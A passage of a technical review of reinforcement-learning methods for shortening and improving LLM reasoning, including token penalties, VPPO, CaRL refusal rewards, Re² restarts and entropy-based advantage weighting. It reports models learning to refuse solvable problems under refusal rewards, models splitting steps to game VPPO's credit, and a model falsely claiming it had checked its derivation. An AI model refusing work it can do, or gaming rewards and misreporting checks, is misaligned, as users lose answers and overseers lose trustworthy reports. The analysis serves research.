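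An ablation on MATH-500 tested whether entropy is a useful guide to which tokens to penalise. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 88.5 per cent accuracy with 1,734 tokens, while AES gave 91.7 per cent with 2,103. Some of the 3.2-point gap may come from the shorter answers rather than the choice of tokens.

AES treats a token that signals uncertainty as harmless early in the trace and suspect later. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) includes a single trace, chosen as an illustration, that fits this pattern. The word "wait" appeared at tokens 54 and 103, where the model caught a misreading and made a small correction. It appeared again at token 575, in a confused passage, and at token 1,273, where the model reopened a step it had already confirmed and generated another 700 tokens. The model was more confident than average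 when it wrote the first two and far less confident when it wrote the last two.

Their method, TokenProbe, extends the idea to whole passages. It treats passages that the model wrote with high confidence as the core of the reasoning, and discourages the rest once an answer exceeds its budget. One version raised Qwen-8B's mean accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 61.9 to 68.3 per cent while cutting tokens from 6,252 to 2,313, but it lowered DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy from 59.6 to 55.9 per cent. The tests stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 on AIME before training, so many of its original answers must have been cut short, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with a higher limit.

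### Crediting the sound part of a failed attempt

DECS, SWAP, AES and TokenProbe all give each wrong answer a single score, even though it may contain many good steps before the mistake. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong rollouts and found at least one sound step before the first error in 88 per cent of them. On average, 34 per cent of the steps came before the error.

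Their method, VPPO, uses a process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. Tokens in a right answer are worth 1, tokens before the first error in a wrong answer are worth 0.5, and the rest are worth 0. VPPO averages these values over each rollout, then subtracts the group's mean from each token's value, without dividing by the standard deviation.

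For example, a jacket costs £80, a sale takes off 25 per cent, and the shop then adds 10 per cent tax. A right solution has three steps: the discount is £20, the sale price is £60, and the final price with tax is £66. One failed attempt gets the first two steps right but then takes 10 per cent of the original price and answers £68. Another goes wrong at once by taking off £25. If all steps are equally long, these are the advantages in two groups of two:

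| Group | Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Every step, if only the answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | £66, right | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| | £68, wrong at step 3 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| Both wrong | £68, wrong at step 3 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |
| | £60.50, wrong at step 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |

In the first group, both rollouts share steps 1 and 2. An ordinary update reinforces those steps in one rollout and penalises them equally in the other, while VPPO reinforces them on balance. In the second group, an ordinary update provides no learning signal, but VPPO reinforces the two sound steps.

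The sound steps in the first group still get a negative advantage in the failed rollout, because the group's mean of 0.67 is above 0.5. This happens whenever more than half of the group's rollouts are correct, so VPPO's positive credit for failed attempts goes mainly to hard problems. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues raised these negative advantages to zero.

The researchers trained three small Qwen3 models and averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks:

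| Model | GRPO | VPPO | GRPO, AIME 2025 | VPPO, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 42.9 | 44.8 | 26.0 | 29.2 |

Two competing methods also scored the steps but combined the scores into one reward for the whole answer. They did worse than plain GRPO on both base models. This result supports assigning credit to particular tokens, although the methods differ in other ways.

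In another experiment, the model failed all 32 attempts at eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, but solved each of the eight at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that these failures often come from going wrong partway through an attempt, not from missing knowledge. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the second test allowed up to 32 continuations from each of 32 attempts, or 1,024 tries. A model with a one-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each try would fail 32 in a row 94 per cent of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 tries 87 per cent of the time, even if the earlier steps didn't help.

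VPPO has no length term, and its reward for sound steps created a new kind of waste. The model has to number its steps, and when everything before the first error earned credit, it began splitting its work into many more steps, which put more text before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding credit from the end of the sound section, for a length equal to that of the question.

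Zeng and colleagues oppose rewarding any part of a failed trace because this may reinforce the tokens that most need rechecking. The objection is strong for their own measure, since a model can be fully confident in a mistake. It is weaker for VPPO, where a separate model judges whether each step is right, but it still applies whenever that model misses an error.

### The price of a wrong cut

The extra computation is modest. The DECS judge took 3 to 5 per cent of the time of each training step, and VPPO's steps took about 1.1 times as long as GRPO's. SWAP scores the known answer at up to 25 points in each rollout but generates no extra text. Measuring every step by sampling, as Li and colleagues did in their second test, would take far more computation. One problem would need 6,400 continuations, with 16 at each of 25 points in 16 rollouts.

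Mistakes in locating the cut may matter more. The DECS judge is over 99 per cent accurate on a single piece of mathematical text, but one false "yes" ends the prefix too early. If it wrongly accepted one piece in 200, a trace with 40 pieces before the true solution would have an 18 per cent chance of a premature cut. A lucky guess creates the same problem even when the judge makes no mistake. If a model writes "maybe 117" and then uses 3,000 tokens to prove it, the whole proof counts as redundant.

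*CLORE* uses a 4-billion-parameter model to edit correct answers, and this editor can delete text anywhere rather than making a single cut. Wu and colleagues then train the main model to prefer the edited version to the original. They use an edited version only if its final answer is still correct, but it could pass this check even if the editor had removed a step that the answer depends on. Adding *CLORE* to GRPO shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers by 15 to 29 per cent across five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and fell by 0.9 on AIME 2025 and 2.1 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems.

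Even if DECS locates the start of the redundant part perfectly, penalising that part can discourage useful checking. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 90 attempts out of 100, it checks every time, and the checks correct five of the ten mistakes. DECS counts the check as redundant in the 90 attempts, but as part of the necessary prefix in the five, because the right answer appears only after the check. The model can't distinguish these cases while it writes. If training removes the checks, every attempt uses fewer tokens, but accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

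Models trained with DECS check their work less. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used words associated with correction and verification much less often, while its use of words associated with exploring alternatives hardly changed. It also solved about as many AIME and AMC problems as the original model when both had up to 128 attempts per problem, so training had not visibly narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

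Feng and colleagues had another model label the reasoning on AIME as PACE training progressed. The share that moved the solution forward rose from 61.5 to 72.5 per cent, while the share spent on verification fell from 14.0 to 9.8 per cent. They conclude that the savings came from needless self-correction and not from constructive reasoning. But the answers became about 55 per cent shorter, so if the shares measure the amount of text and the starting figures describe the original model, verification fell by about two-thirds and forward reasoning by nearly half.

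## Rewarding a model for giving up or starting again

When a model can't solve a problem, cutting the redundant part of its answer does not help, and a length penalty on wrong answers can at best make them shorter. Some designs instead give the model an alternative to guessing, either by rewarding it for admitting that it has no solution or by letting it abandon an attempt and start again.

### How models handle problems they cannot solve

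Guan and colleagues' *Knowing When to Quit* named the problem futile reasoning and studied it with Countdown puzzles, in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target from several given numbers, using every number once. Adding numbers makes the puzzle harder without requiring more knowledge. The researchers tested five open models, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, on puzzles with three to eight numbers.

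With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never refused, although Qwen3-8B got more than 65 per cent of the eight-number puzzles wrong. A prompt inviting them to give up made Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2 refuse more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. Even with this prompt, the models went ahead with more than 80 per cent of futile attempts at the hardest puzzles. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same pattern in 11 leading models of the time. Its prompts stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, against a reward of 1 point for a right one, yet the models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time.

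Guan and colleagues sorted the Countdown failures into three patterns. In 57 to 68 per cent of them, depending on difficulty, the model gave a specious derivation, which looks sound but hides an error. Asked to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6, for example, a model offered

(67 − (8 × 6 + 12/6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10)

This equals 17, but it uses the 6 twice. The model checked its list of numbers and wrote that each appeared once. In another 30 to 40 per cent of failures, the model endlessly proposed new combinations. Outright loops accounted for 13 per cent of failures on the easiest puzzles and 2 per cent on the hardest, so a program that detects only repetition would miss nearly all the futile reasoning on hard puzzles.

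To measure how many tokens a model wastes on puzzles it can't solve, the researchers prompted Qwen3-32B to refuse when necessary and counted a puzzle as beyond it if no more than half of its attempts were right. Answers to such puzzles used two to three times as many tokens as proper refusals. Difficulty may explain part of that gap, because harder puzzles take more tokens anyway and the model refused a smaller share of these puzzles as they got harder.

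People seem to behave differently from models. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared attempts at the same visual puzzles. Successful human attempts took about 27 per cent longer than failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result comes from comparing different models and could partly reflect weaker models writing more.

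### When answering pays

Guan and colleagues' remedy, Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning (CaRL), gives a right answer +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. To see what this encourages, let a refusal earn a and a wrong answer cost w. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)w on average. That is more than a refusal earns when

p > (a + w)/(1 + w)

| Reward for refusing (a) | Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
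|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10/11 |

The first row is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, under which a guess never scores worse than a refusal. The second is CaRL's reward, the third is a variant that Guan and colleagues also tested, and the fourth is one of the settings that Mohamadi and colleagues used.

The reward formula does not depend on length. A refusal after 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 500, so any saving in tokens must be indirect.

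### Rewriting failures as refusals

A reward for refusing has no effect until the model refuses. If it refuses once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts contain a refusal to reinforce. Guan and colleagues therefore create refusals from wrong rollouts. They copy each rollout's reasoning up to the final answer, insert an apology for not solving the problem, and have the model add a short summary of how far it got. The edited copy earns 0 and joins the group alongside the original, which earns −1.

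GRPO then computes advantages over the enlarged group. With k right answers and m wrong ones, there are also m rewritten refusals, so the mean reward is (k − m)/(k + 2m). A refusal earns 0, which is above this mean only if m is greater than k. The model therefore learns to refuse only on problems where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which matches the threshold of 1/2. These are the advantages for groups that start with 16 rollouts:

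| Right | Wrong | Right answer | Rewritten refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 12 | +1.84 | +0.41 | −1.02 |
| 1 | 15 | +2.60 | +0.81 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 16 | | +1.00 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the original 16 rollouts would have taught the model nothing, because they all earn −1. The rewritten versions teach it how to end a response but not when to stop reasoning, since each pair shares the same full-length reasoning. The updates from advantages of +1 and −1 roughly cancel on that shared text, and only the endings differ. In groups with some right answers, the shared reasoning is penalised on balance, which may explain part of the shortening that CaRL achieved.

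Without the rewriting, Qwen3-8B did not learn to refuse. Its futile rate, the share of its failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, ended at 99 per cent when a refusal earned 0 and 98 per cent when it earned 0.5. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of refusals in the model's own rollouts. That explanation fits their statement that untrained models never refuse, but their results show refusal rates before training of 13.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 7.9 per cent for Qwen3-14B. At 13.9 per cent, about nine in ten groups of 16 rollouts would contain a refusal if refusals were spread evenly. The 14-billion-parameter model also started with fewer refusals, yet it learned to refuse from the reward alone. The paper does not explain the conflict, but one possible explanation is that the training program recognised only certain phrases as refusals and marked the rest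 as wrong answers.

### CaRL's results

Guan and colleagues trained both models on Countdown puzzles with four, six and eight numbers. They also tested the models on Sudoku, which was not in the training data and needs much longer reasoning. "Fine-tuning" in the table means training the model to imitate a fixed set of right answers and refusals. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Countdown accuracy | Countdown futile rate | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku futile rate |
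|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B**, before training | 59.7 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 89.4 |
| Right +1, anything else −1 | 64.1 | 99.0 | 43.3 | 85.0 |
| Refusal earns 0, no rewriting | 62.7 | 99.0 | 44.6 | 86.0 |
| Refusal earns 0.5, no rewriting | 63.4 | 98.0 | 45.3 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.1 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| CaRL | 61.0 | 7.0 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| **14B**, before training | 63.3 | 78.6 | 50.8 | 80.5 |
| Right +1, anything else −1 | 56.4 | 95.0 | 43.6 | 83.0 |
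| Refusal earns 0, no rewriting | 68.2 | 23.0 | 48.4 | 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.1 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| CaRL | 67.3 | 1.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

On Countdown, CaRL cut wrong answers from about 26 per cent of the smaller model's responses to 2 or 3 per cent, and from 29 per cent of the larger model's to less than 1 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly over the starting models, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it was 3 points lower than with training for accuracy alone.

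A low futile rate does not by itself show that a model has improved, because a model can reach zero by refusing every problem. The fine-tuned models came close to this on Sudoku, refusing more than 90 per cent of the puzzles and solving none. CaRL avoided this failure, and the smaller model kept its Sudoku accuracy while its futile rate halved.

The larger model's Sudoku accuracy fell from 50.75 to 44.87 per cent. Some of this loss probably comes from training only on Countdown rather than from learning to refuse, since the version trained only for accuracy lost even more and its futile rate hardly changed. Still, CaRL scored 3.5 points lower than the reward without rewriting. Neither gap is very reliable, because the test used 100 Sudoku puzzles and each method was apparently trained only once.

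Guan and colleagues report a token reduction of nearly 33 per cent, but this is measured against the fine-tuned model, which wrote the longest answers. These are the mean lengths for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Four numbers | Six numbers | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2,327 | 6,476 | 9,133 |
| Reward for refusing, no rewriting | 2,240 | 4,948 | 7,042 |
| CaRL | 1,804 | 4,188 | 6,156 |

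CaRL shortened outputs by 13 per cent on the eight-number puzzles and 19 per cent on the four-number ones, compared with the reward alone. The study gives no lengths for the untrained model on Countdown.

It does compare CaRL with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on two standard benchmarks. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 75.4 to 74.6 per cent, and mean length fell by 16 per cent to 12,411 tokens. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 59.9 to 58.3 per cent, and mean length fell by 25 per cent to 5,620 tokens. The researchers also report a score that counts a refusal as half a right answer, which implies refusal rates of about 8 per cent on AIME and 19 per cent on GPQA. Wrong answers on GPQA therefore fell from 40 to about 23 per cent of responses, which is worth the loss of accuracy if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The researchers report no run without a refusal reward on these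 benchmarks, so ordinary training could account for some of the reduction in length.

### Restarting after a bad opening

A refusal ends the attempt, even though another attempt might succeed. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to abandon a bad attempt and solve the problem again from the beginning. It discards the whole attempt, including any sound steps, whereas VPPO gives credit for the sound steps in a failed attempt.

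Wang and colleagues base their case for restarting on a test of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC problems and DeepScaleR-1.5B on AIME 2025. They cut wrong responses after 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of their length, had the model continue from each cut, and compared its accuracy with that of fresh attempts. For most wrong responses, continuing from the first 20 per cent was already clearly less accurate than starting again, and accuracy fell further with later cuts. They conclude that a model rarely recovers from a misguided start.

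"Rarely" is too strong for some of these cases. The test uses two thresholds for a drop in success rate, relative falls of 25 and 75 per cent. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from scratch and 45 per cent of the time after a bad opening meets the lower threshold, yet it still recovers often. The test does show that starting again is often more likely to succeed than continuing.

Training puts a value on that bet. For each problem the model writes eight full responses, and the program cuts each at a random point in its first 80 per cent. The model then writes eight continuations from each of the eight openings. In each continuation it either gives an answer or writes that it would be better to redo the question, which ends the attempt. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A restart earns the estimated chance that starting over would lead to a right answer:

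r = P(right) · (1 − P(restart)⁵) / (1 − P(restart))

The two probabilities come from the 56 continuations of the other seven openings, and the exponent allows for up to five rounds. Suppose 21 of the 56 are right, 21 are wrong and 14 are restarts. Then P(right) is 0.375, P(restart) is 0.25 and the reward is 0.5, because half of the attempts that reach an answer are right. The table applies this reward to a bad opening and a good opening, with advantages computed among the eight continuations of each opening.

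| Opening | Right / wrong / restart | Right answer | Restart | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 / 4 / 3 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Good | 6 / 1 / 1 | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |

The same restart reward therefore encourages quitting after the bad opening and discourages it after the good one. Unlike CaRL's fixed reward of 0, it is also higher for problems the model usually solves.

During training, the restart rate rose from 0.5 per cent to over 30 per cent without prior fine-tuning, although the prompt explicitly offered the option. Manual inspection of the traces suggested that early restarts followed superficial signs, such as nearing the token limit, while later ones were more closely related to whether the approach was sound. The next table compares the method's accuracy (in per cent) with that of DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, after both had generated the same number of training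 tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, Re² | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, Re² | Mean of five, DAPO | Mean of five, Re² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.2 | 28.5 | 15.7 | 23.4 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.4 | 47.2 | 26.5 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 60.5 |

These scores overstate Re²'s advantage, because at test time its models could restart without limit until they gave an answer, while the DAPO models had one attempt. When the researchers compared the methods with equal numbers of samples, counting each restart as a sample and taking a majority vote, Re² was consistently better only above 64 samples and could do worse with few.

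Re² therefore does more to raise accuracy by using extra tokens than to save tokens. By the end of training, abandoned attempts were about as long as finished ones. A model that restarts 30 per cent of the time needs 1.4 attempts per answer on average, and one that restarts 90 per cent of the time needs ten. On problems that the starting model could never solve, the trained model restarted almost every time. The reward does not prevent this, because if no continuation is right, a restart earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Re² helped most on problems that DAPO's model solved about half the time, where accuracy rose from 51.2 to 81.7 per cent.

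### Stopping when success becomes unlikely

Neither design directly specifies when in a trace the model should stop. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for this in a different paper also called *Knowing When to Quit*. They leave the model unchanged and assign a reward r to abstaining, representing the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. At every token, the rule compares r with V, the chance that the finished answer will be right given the text so far, and stops generation as soon as V falls below r.

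If V is exact, the rule can't lower the average reward, because each time it stops a trace, it replaces a continuation worth V with a fallback worth more, and it leaves every other trace unchanged. The rule is the answer-or-refuse threshold with w = 0, applied continuously instead of once at the end.

The rule can still stop too early. Suppose r is 0.3 and V has fallen to 0.25 partway through a trace, where the model is about to try one last idea. The idea has a one-in-four chance of working, which would raise V to 0.9. If it fails, V falls to about 0.03. Stopping now earns 0.3, while trying the idea and abstaining only if it fails earns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. Davidov and colleagues call this gain the option value of waiting. In their proofs, it is the amount by which a check at a later fixed point could beat their rule. They prove the rule optimal only for a model that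 is itself optimal. Such a model would always write a correct answer if one existed, so it would have no failed searches to abandon midway.

In practice, a small network estimates V from the model's internal activations. Davidov and colleagues train it on completed traces, labelling every position with whether the final answer was right. They tested the rule on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured accuracy on the questions the model went on to answer. On OlympiadBench, Phi-3's accuracy was 16 per cent without abstention. When the rule stopped 90 per cent of its attempts, accuracy on the rest was 64 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the best competing method. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43 to 91 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the best competing method. On average, the rule stopped traces before the halfway point.

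To make these gains, the models give up on many questions they would have answered correctly. Phi-3 answered a tenth of the questions and got 64 per cent of those right, which is only 6.4 per cent of the benchmark, so it lost more than half of the problems it could solve. Qwen lost nearly four-fifths. A 90 per cent abstention rate is an extreme setting, and a good fallback could make up for the loss. Both models write fairly short solutions, so the experiments don't show how well the estimate works over a search of 10,000 tokens.

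### Quitting too soon

The main objection to rewarding refusal is that a model may stop trying problems it could have learned to solve. With GRPO, a model learns hard problems from its rare successes. If it solves a problem once in 16 tries, a group of 16 full attempts contains at least one success 64 per cent of the time. If it starts refusing nine times out of ten, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. CaRL pushes the model towards refusing such a problem, because the single right answer gets an advantage of +2.60, while the 15 rewritten refusals get +0.81 each, or about +12 in total.

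Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with different penalties for wrong answers support the objection. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, a third of them hard, about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model came to refuse every puzzle. A likely reason is that it was not yet 95 per cent reliable on any kind of puzzle, so refusing earned the most reward on average, and from then on it produced no right answers to learn from. With a penalty of 10, it refused 97 per cent of the easy puzzles around step 80, then recovered and refused only 10 per cent by step 300.

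The model never recovered on the hard puzzles and refused more than 95 per cent of them throughout. The same model trained with no penalty for errors solved 84 per cent of all the puzzles, so it must have solved at least about half of the hard ones, even if all its failures were among them. Refusing the hard puzzles follows from a threshold of 91 per cent, but a user who wanted them solved would be worse off.

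Models can also stop too soon without being rewarded for it. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about small details in large, cluttered images, such as the colour of one person's shoes. The model can zoom in on up to ten regions before answering. Of the failures, 75.1 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 85.4 per cent of Gemma4-E4B's came from giving up or answering without enough evidence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen still stopped too soon in 24 per cent of its attempts, down from 29 per cent.

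This is the opposite of the Countdown result, where models went on too long. To continue, a Countdown model can always write down another combination, whereas a visual search model has to choose somewhere new to look. The study shows that premature quitting can be the main cause of failure. It does not test a refusal reward, but rewarding quitting in such a task would probably make performance worse.

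Sarch and colleagues trained the model to persist instead. When an answer is wrong, the training program deletes it and the reasoning just before it, keeps the earlier search history, adds a sentence about looking elsewhere and forces another zoom. This rescued 18 to 29 per cent of failed attempts and cut the number of groups with no right answer by about 40 per cent. The table gives Qwen's percentage accuracy on the VisualProbe benchmark.

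| Training | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| The same, forced to use every zoom when tested | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| Extra fresh attempts at unsolved problems | 59.4 | 68.0 |
| Continuing from the failed attempt | 66.0 | 70.3 |

Continuing worked better than starting again, which seems to contradict Re². But a failed attempt in visual search is useful because it rules out the regions already inspected, and the method removes the faulty reasoning at the end. In mathematics, a wrong opening stays in the context and misleads the model's later reasoning. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of restarting, because only the persistent model had an extra check at test time that could send it back to search.

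The simplest way to reward refusal without making the model give up on so many solvable problems is to keep the penalty for wrong answers low. On the harder levels of the MATH collection, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a penalty of 1, and wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 6.3 per cent while right answers fell only from about 88.6 to 87.6 per cent. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8 per cent, but right answers fell to about 63 per cent.

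A model that refuses can also be asked again. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with the logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1, repeating the question after each "I don't know" for up to 64 tries in all. Its accuracy rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, so it could evidently solve many of the puzzles it had first refused. The repeated tries use some of the tokens that refusing had saved, and they raised the share of wrong or unusable responses from 3 to 7 per cent.

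In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the reward for refusing during training. A refusal earns λ(τ − β), where β is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct and τ is a target that rises towards 1. If λ is 1 and the model solves a problem three times in ten, refusing earns −0.1 when τ is 0.2, so the model has reason to keep trying. When τ is 0.9, refusing earns 0.6, twice the average reward for answering. This gives the model time to learn before refusing becomes the better option.

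On Qwen3-1.7B, the method refused 10.6 per cent of problems with an accuracy of 45.5 per cent, while TruthRL, an earlier method with a fixed three-way reward, refused 18.6 per cent with an accuracy of 39.0 per cent. The two methods also handle contradictory problems differently, so the rising target may not be the cause of the improvement. In another comparison, the rising target produced more refusals than a fixed one, 6.9 against 4.4 per cent.

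The formula also has a weakness late in training. A refusal does not count as a correct answer, so refusing lowers β and raises the reward for refusing again. Suppose τ and λ are 1 and the model solves a problem in 60 per cent of its tries. If it always tries, β is 0.6 and a refusal earns 0.4, while answering earns 0.6 on average. If it refuses half the time, β drops to 0.3 and a refusal earns 0.7, so refusing now earns more than answering, even though the model usually solves the problem when it tries.

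The remaining option is to train the model to keep trying and let something separate decide when to stop. Davidov and colleagues' rule works this way, since it never changes the model and a developer can adjust r afterwards. Sarch and colleagues also trained their persistent model to judge whether to accept its own answer or search again. Without that part of the training, accuracy on all problems fell from 70.3 to 66.6 per cent. The judgement is still far from perfect, as the persistent model went back over the same region without learning anything new in 63 per cent of its attempts, compared with 2 per cent after ordinary training.

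## Protecting exploration through the policy update

Training can narrow a model's search even when nothing rewards it for giving up. Each update makes the approaches that worked more likely, and after enough updates the model may try the same few on every problem. Several recent methods try to prevent this by changing how strongly each right or wrong rollout moves the model, without using response length.

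### Entropy and entropy bonuses

Most of these methods track entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. If the model gives token v a probability of p(v), the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50 per cent, 0.33 if the split is 90 to 10, and 0.06 if it is 99 to 1.

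The standard way to keep entropy up is to add a bonus, λH, to the quantity that training maximises. The bonus depends only on the options' probabilities, not on what the options are. Moving from a 90–10 split to an even one raises entropy by 0.37 nats whether the model is choosing between two promising methods or between the right and wrong discount on an £80 jacket.

This problem is worse in language models. They choose from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, most of which make no sense at any given point, so a bonus can reward choosing nonsensical tokens. Their traces are also long, and if the bonus gives these tokens a total probability of 0.01 per cent at each step, 39 per cent of 5,000-token traces will contain at least one.

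### Separate weights for right and wrong answers

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, try to separate useful uncertainty from the rest. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO's advantages depend only on the solve rate p. They are √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. The researchers' method, AsymGRPO, replaces the square roots with two adjustable exponents:

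right: ((1 − p)/p)^β₊

wrong: −(p/(1 − p))^β₋

Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO. If both are 0, every right answer gets +1 and every wrong answer gets −1, as in a version of the older REINFORCE algorithm. The table compares GRPO with the researchers' final setting, β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.4, for groups of eight.

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | AsymGRPO, right | AsymGRPO, wrong |
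|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +5.76 | −0.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.17 | −2.18 |

A rare success on a hard problem counts more than twice as much as under GRPO, and a routine success on an easy problem counts less than half as much.

Gu and colleagues tested each exponent separately by setting it to 0.5 and the other to 0, then compared the results with REINFORCE. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off.

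- Scaling only the right answers raised entropy and accuracy, and fewer groups had no right answer. The researchers call the added entropy productive.
- Scaling only the wrong answers lowered entropy, yet accuracy still rose. They call the entropy that disappeared noisy. Their explanation for the gain is that failed attempts often share long openings with successful ones, so a full penalty for every failure also makes the successful ones less likely.
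- Adding an entropy bonus to REINFORCE raised entropy, but accuracy stayed below that of the first version, and the share of groups with no right answer hardly changed.

These labels are partly circular, because the researchers call entropy productive when the run with more of it scored higher. The labels also describe averages over a whole run, so a developer can't use them to decide which uncertain tokens to protect. The first version also gave rare successes more weight relative to common ones, and that change alone could raise accuracy, with higher entropy as a side effect.

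The main results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, are these:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 46.9 |
| REINFORCE | 86.6 | 28.7 | 24.7 | 53.7 |
| GRPO | 88.2 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 88.2 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 88.9 | 36.3 | 30.0 | 58.1 |
| GRPO with higher clipping limit | 90.1 | 34.7 | 32.3 | 58.8 |
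| AsymGRPO, both exponents 0.7 | 88.5 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 57.1 |
| AsymGRPO, 0.9 and 0.4 | 89.3 | 39.3 | 28.7 | 59.4 |

The clipping limit caps how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from, say, 1 to 1.2 per cent. The higher limit here was 28 per cent.

AsymGRPO gained 2.9 points over GRPO but only 0.6 over the higher clipping limit, a much simpler change. AsymGRPO is also sensitive to its settings. Raising β₋ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the mean to 56.6 per cent, about the same as GRPO's. The reported setting scored best in a grid search on these same benchmarks, so the result is somewhat optimistic. On two other models, AsymGRPO beat GRPO by 2.1 and 2.3 points. Its entropy stayed close to GRPO's, so higher overall entropy does not explain the gain.

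In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that multiplying the advantages of all right answers lowered entropy, while multiplying those of all wrong answers raised it. This is compatible with the opposite result above, because GRPO's scaling tends to weaken the total push from right answers. Compared with REINFORCE, it cuts a right answer's advantage from 1 to 0.38 on a problem that the model solves seven times in eight, and easy problems supply most of the right answers. By Tang and colleagues' finding, weakening that push should raise entropy.

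Giving more weight to hard problems may also help some models more than others. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tried several such weightings, most of which also penalised the answers in groups where every rollout failed. A base model that initially solved about 2.5 per cent of arithmetic puzzles reached about 80 per cent with two of these weightings, compared with 74 per cent with GRPO. The weighting made no meaningful difference for two models that could already reason, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

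### Rewarding unusual right answers

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, look for variety in what each rollout would teach the model. Two solutions in different words may change the model in almost the same way. Their method, G²RL, represents each rollout by a vector that approximates the direction in which training on it would push the model. A rollout's novelty is

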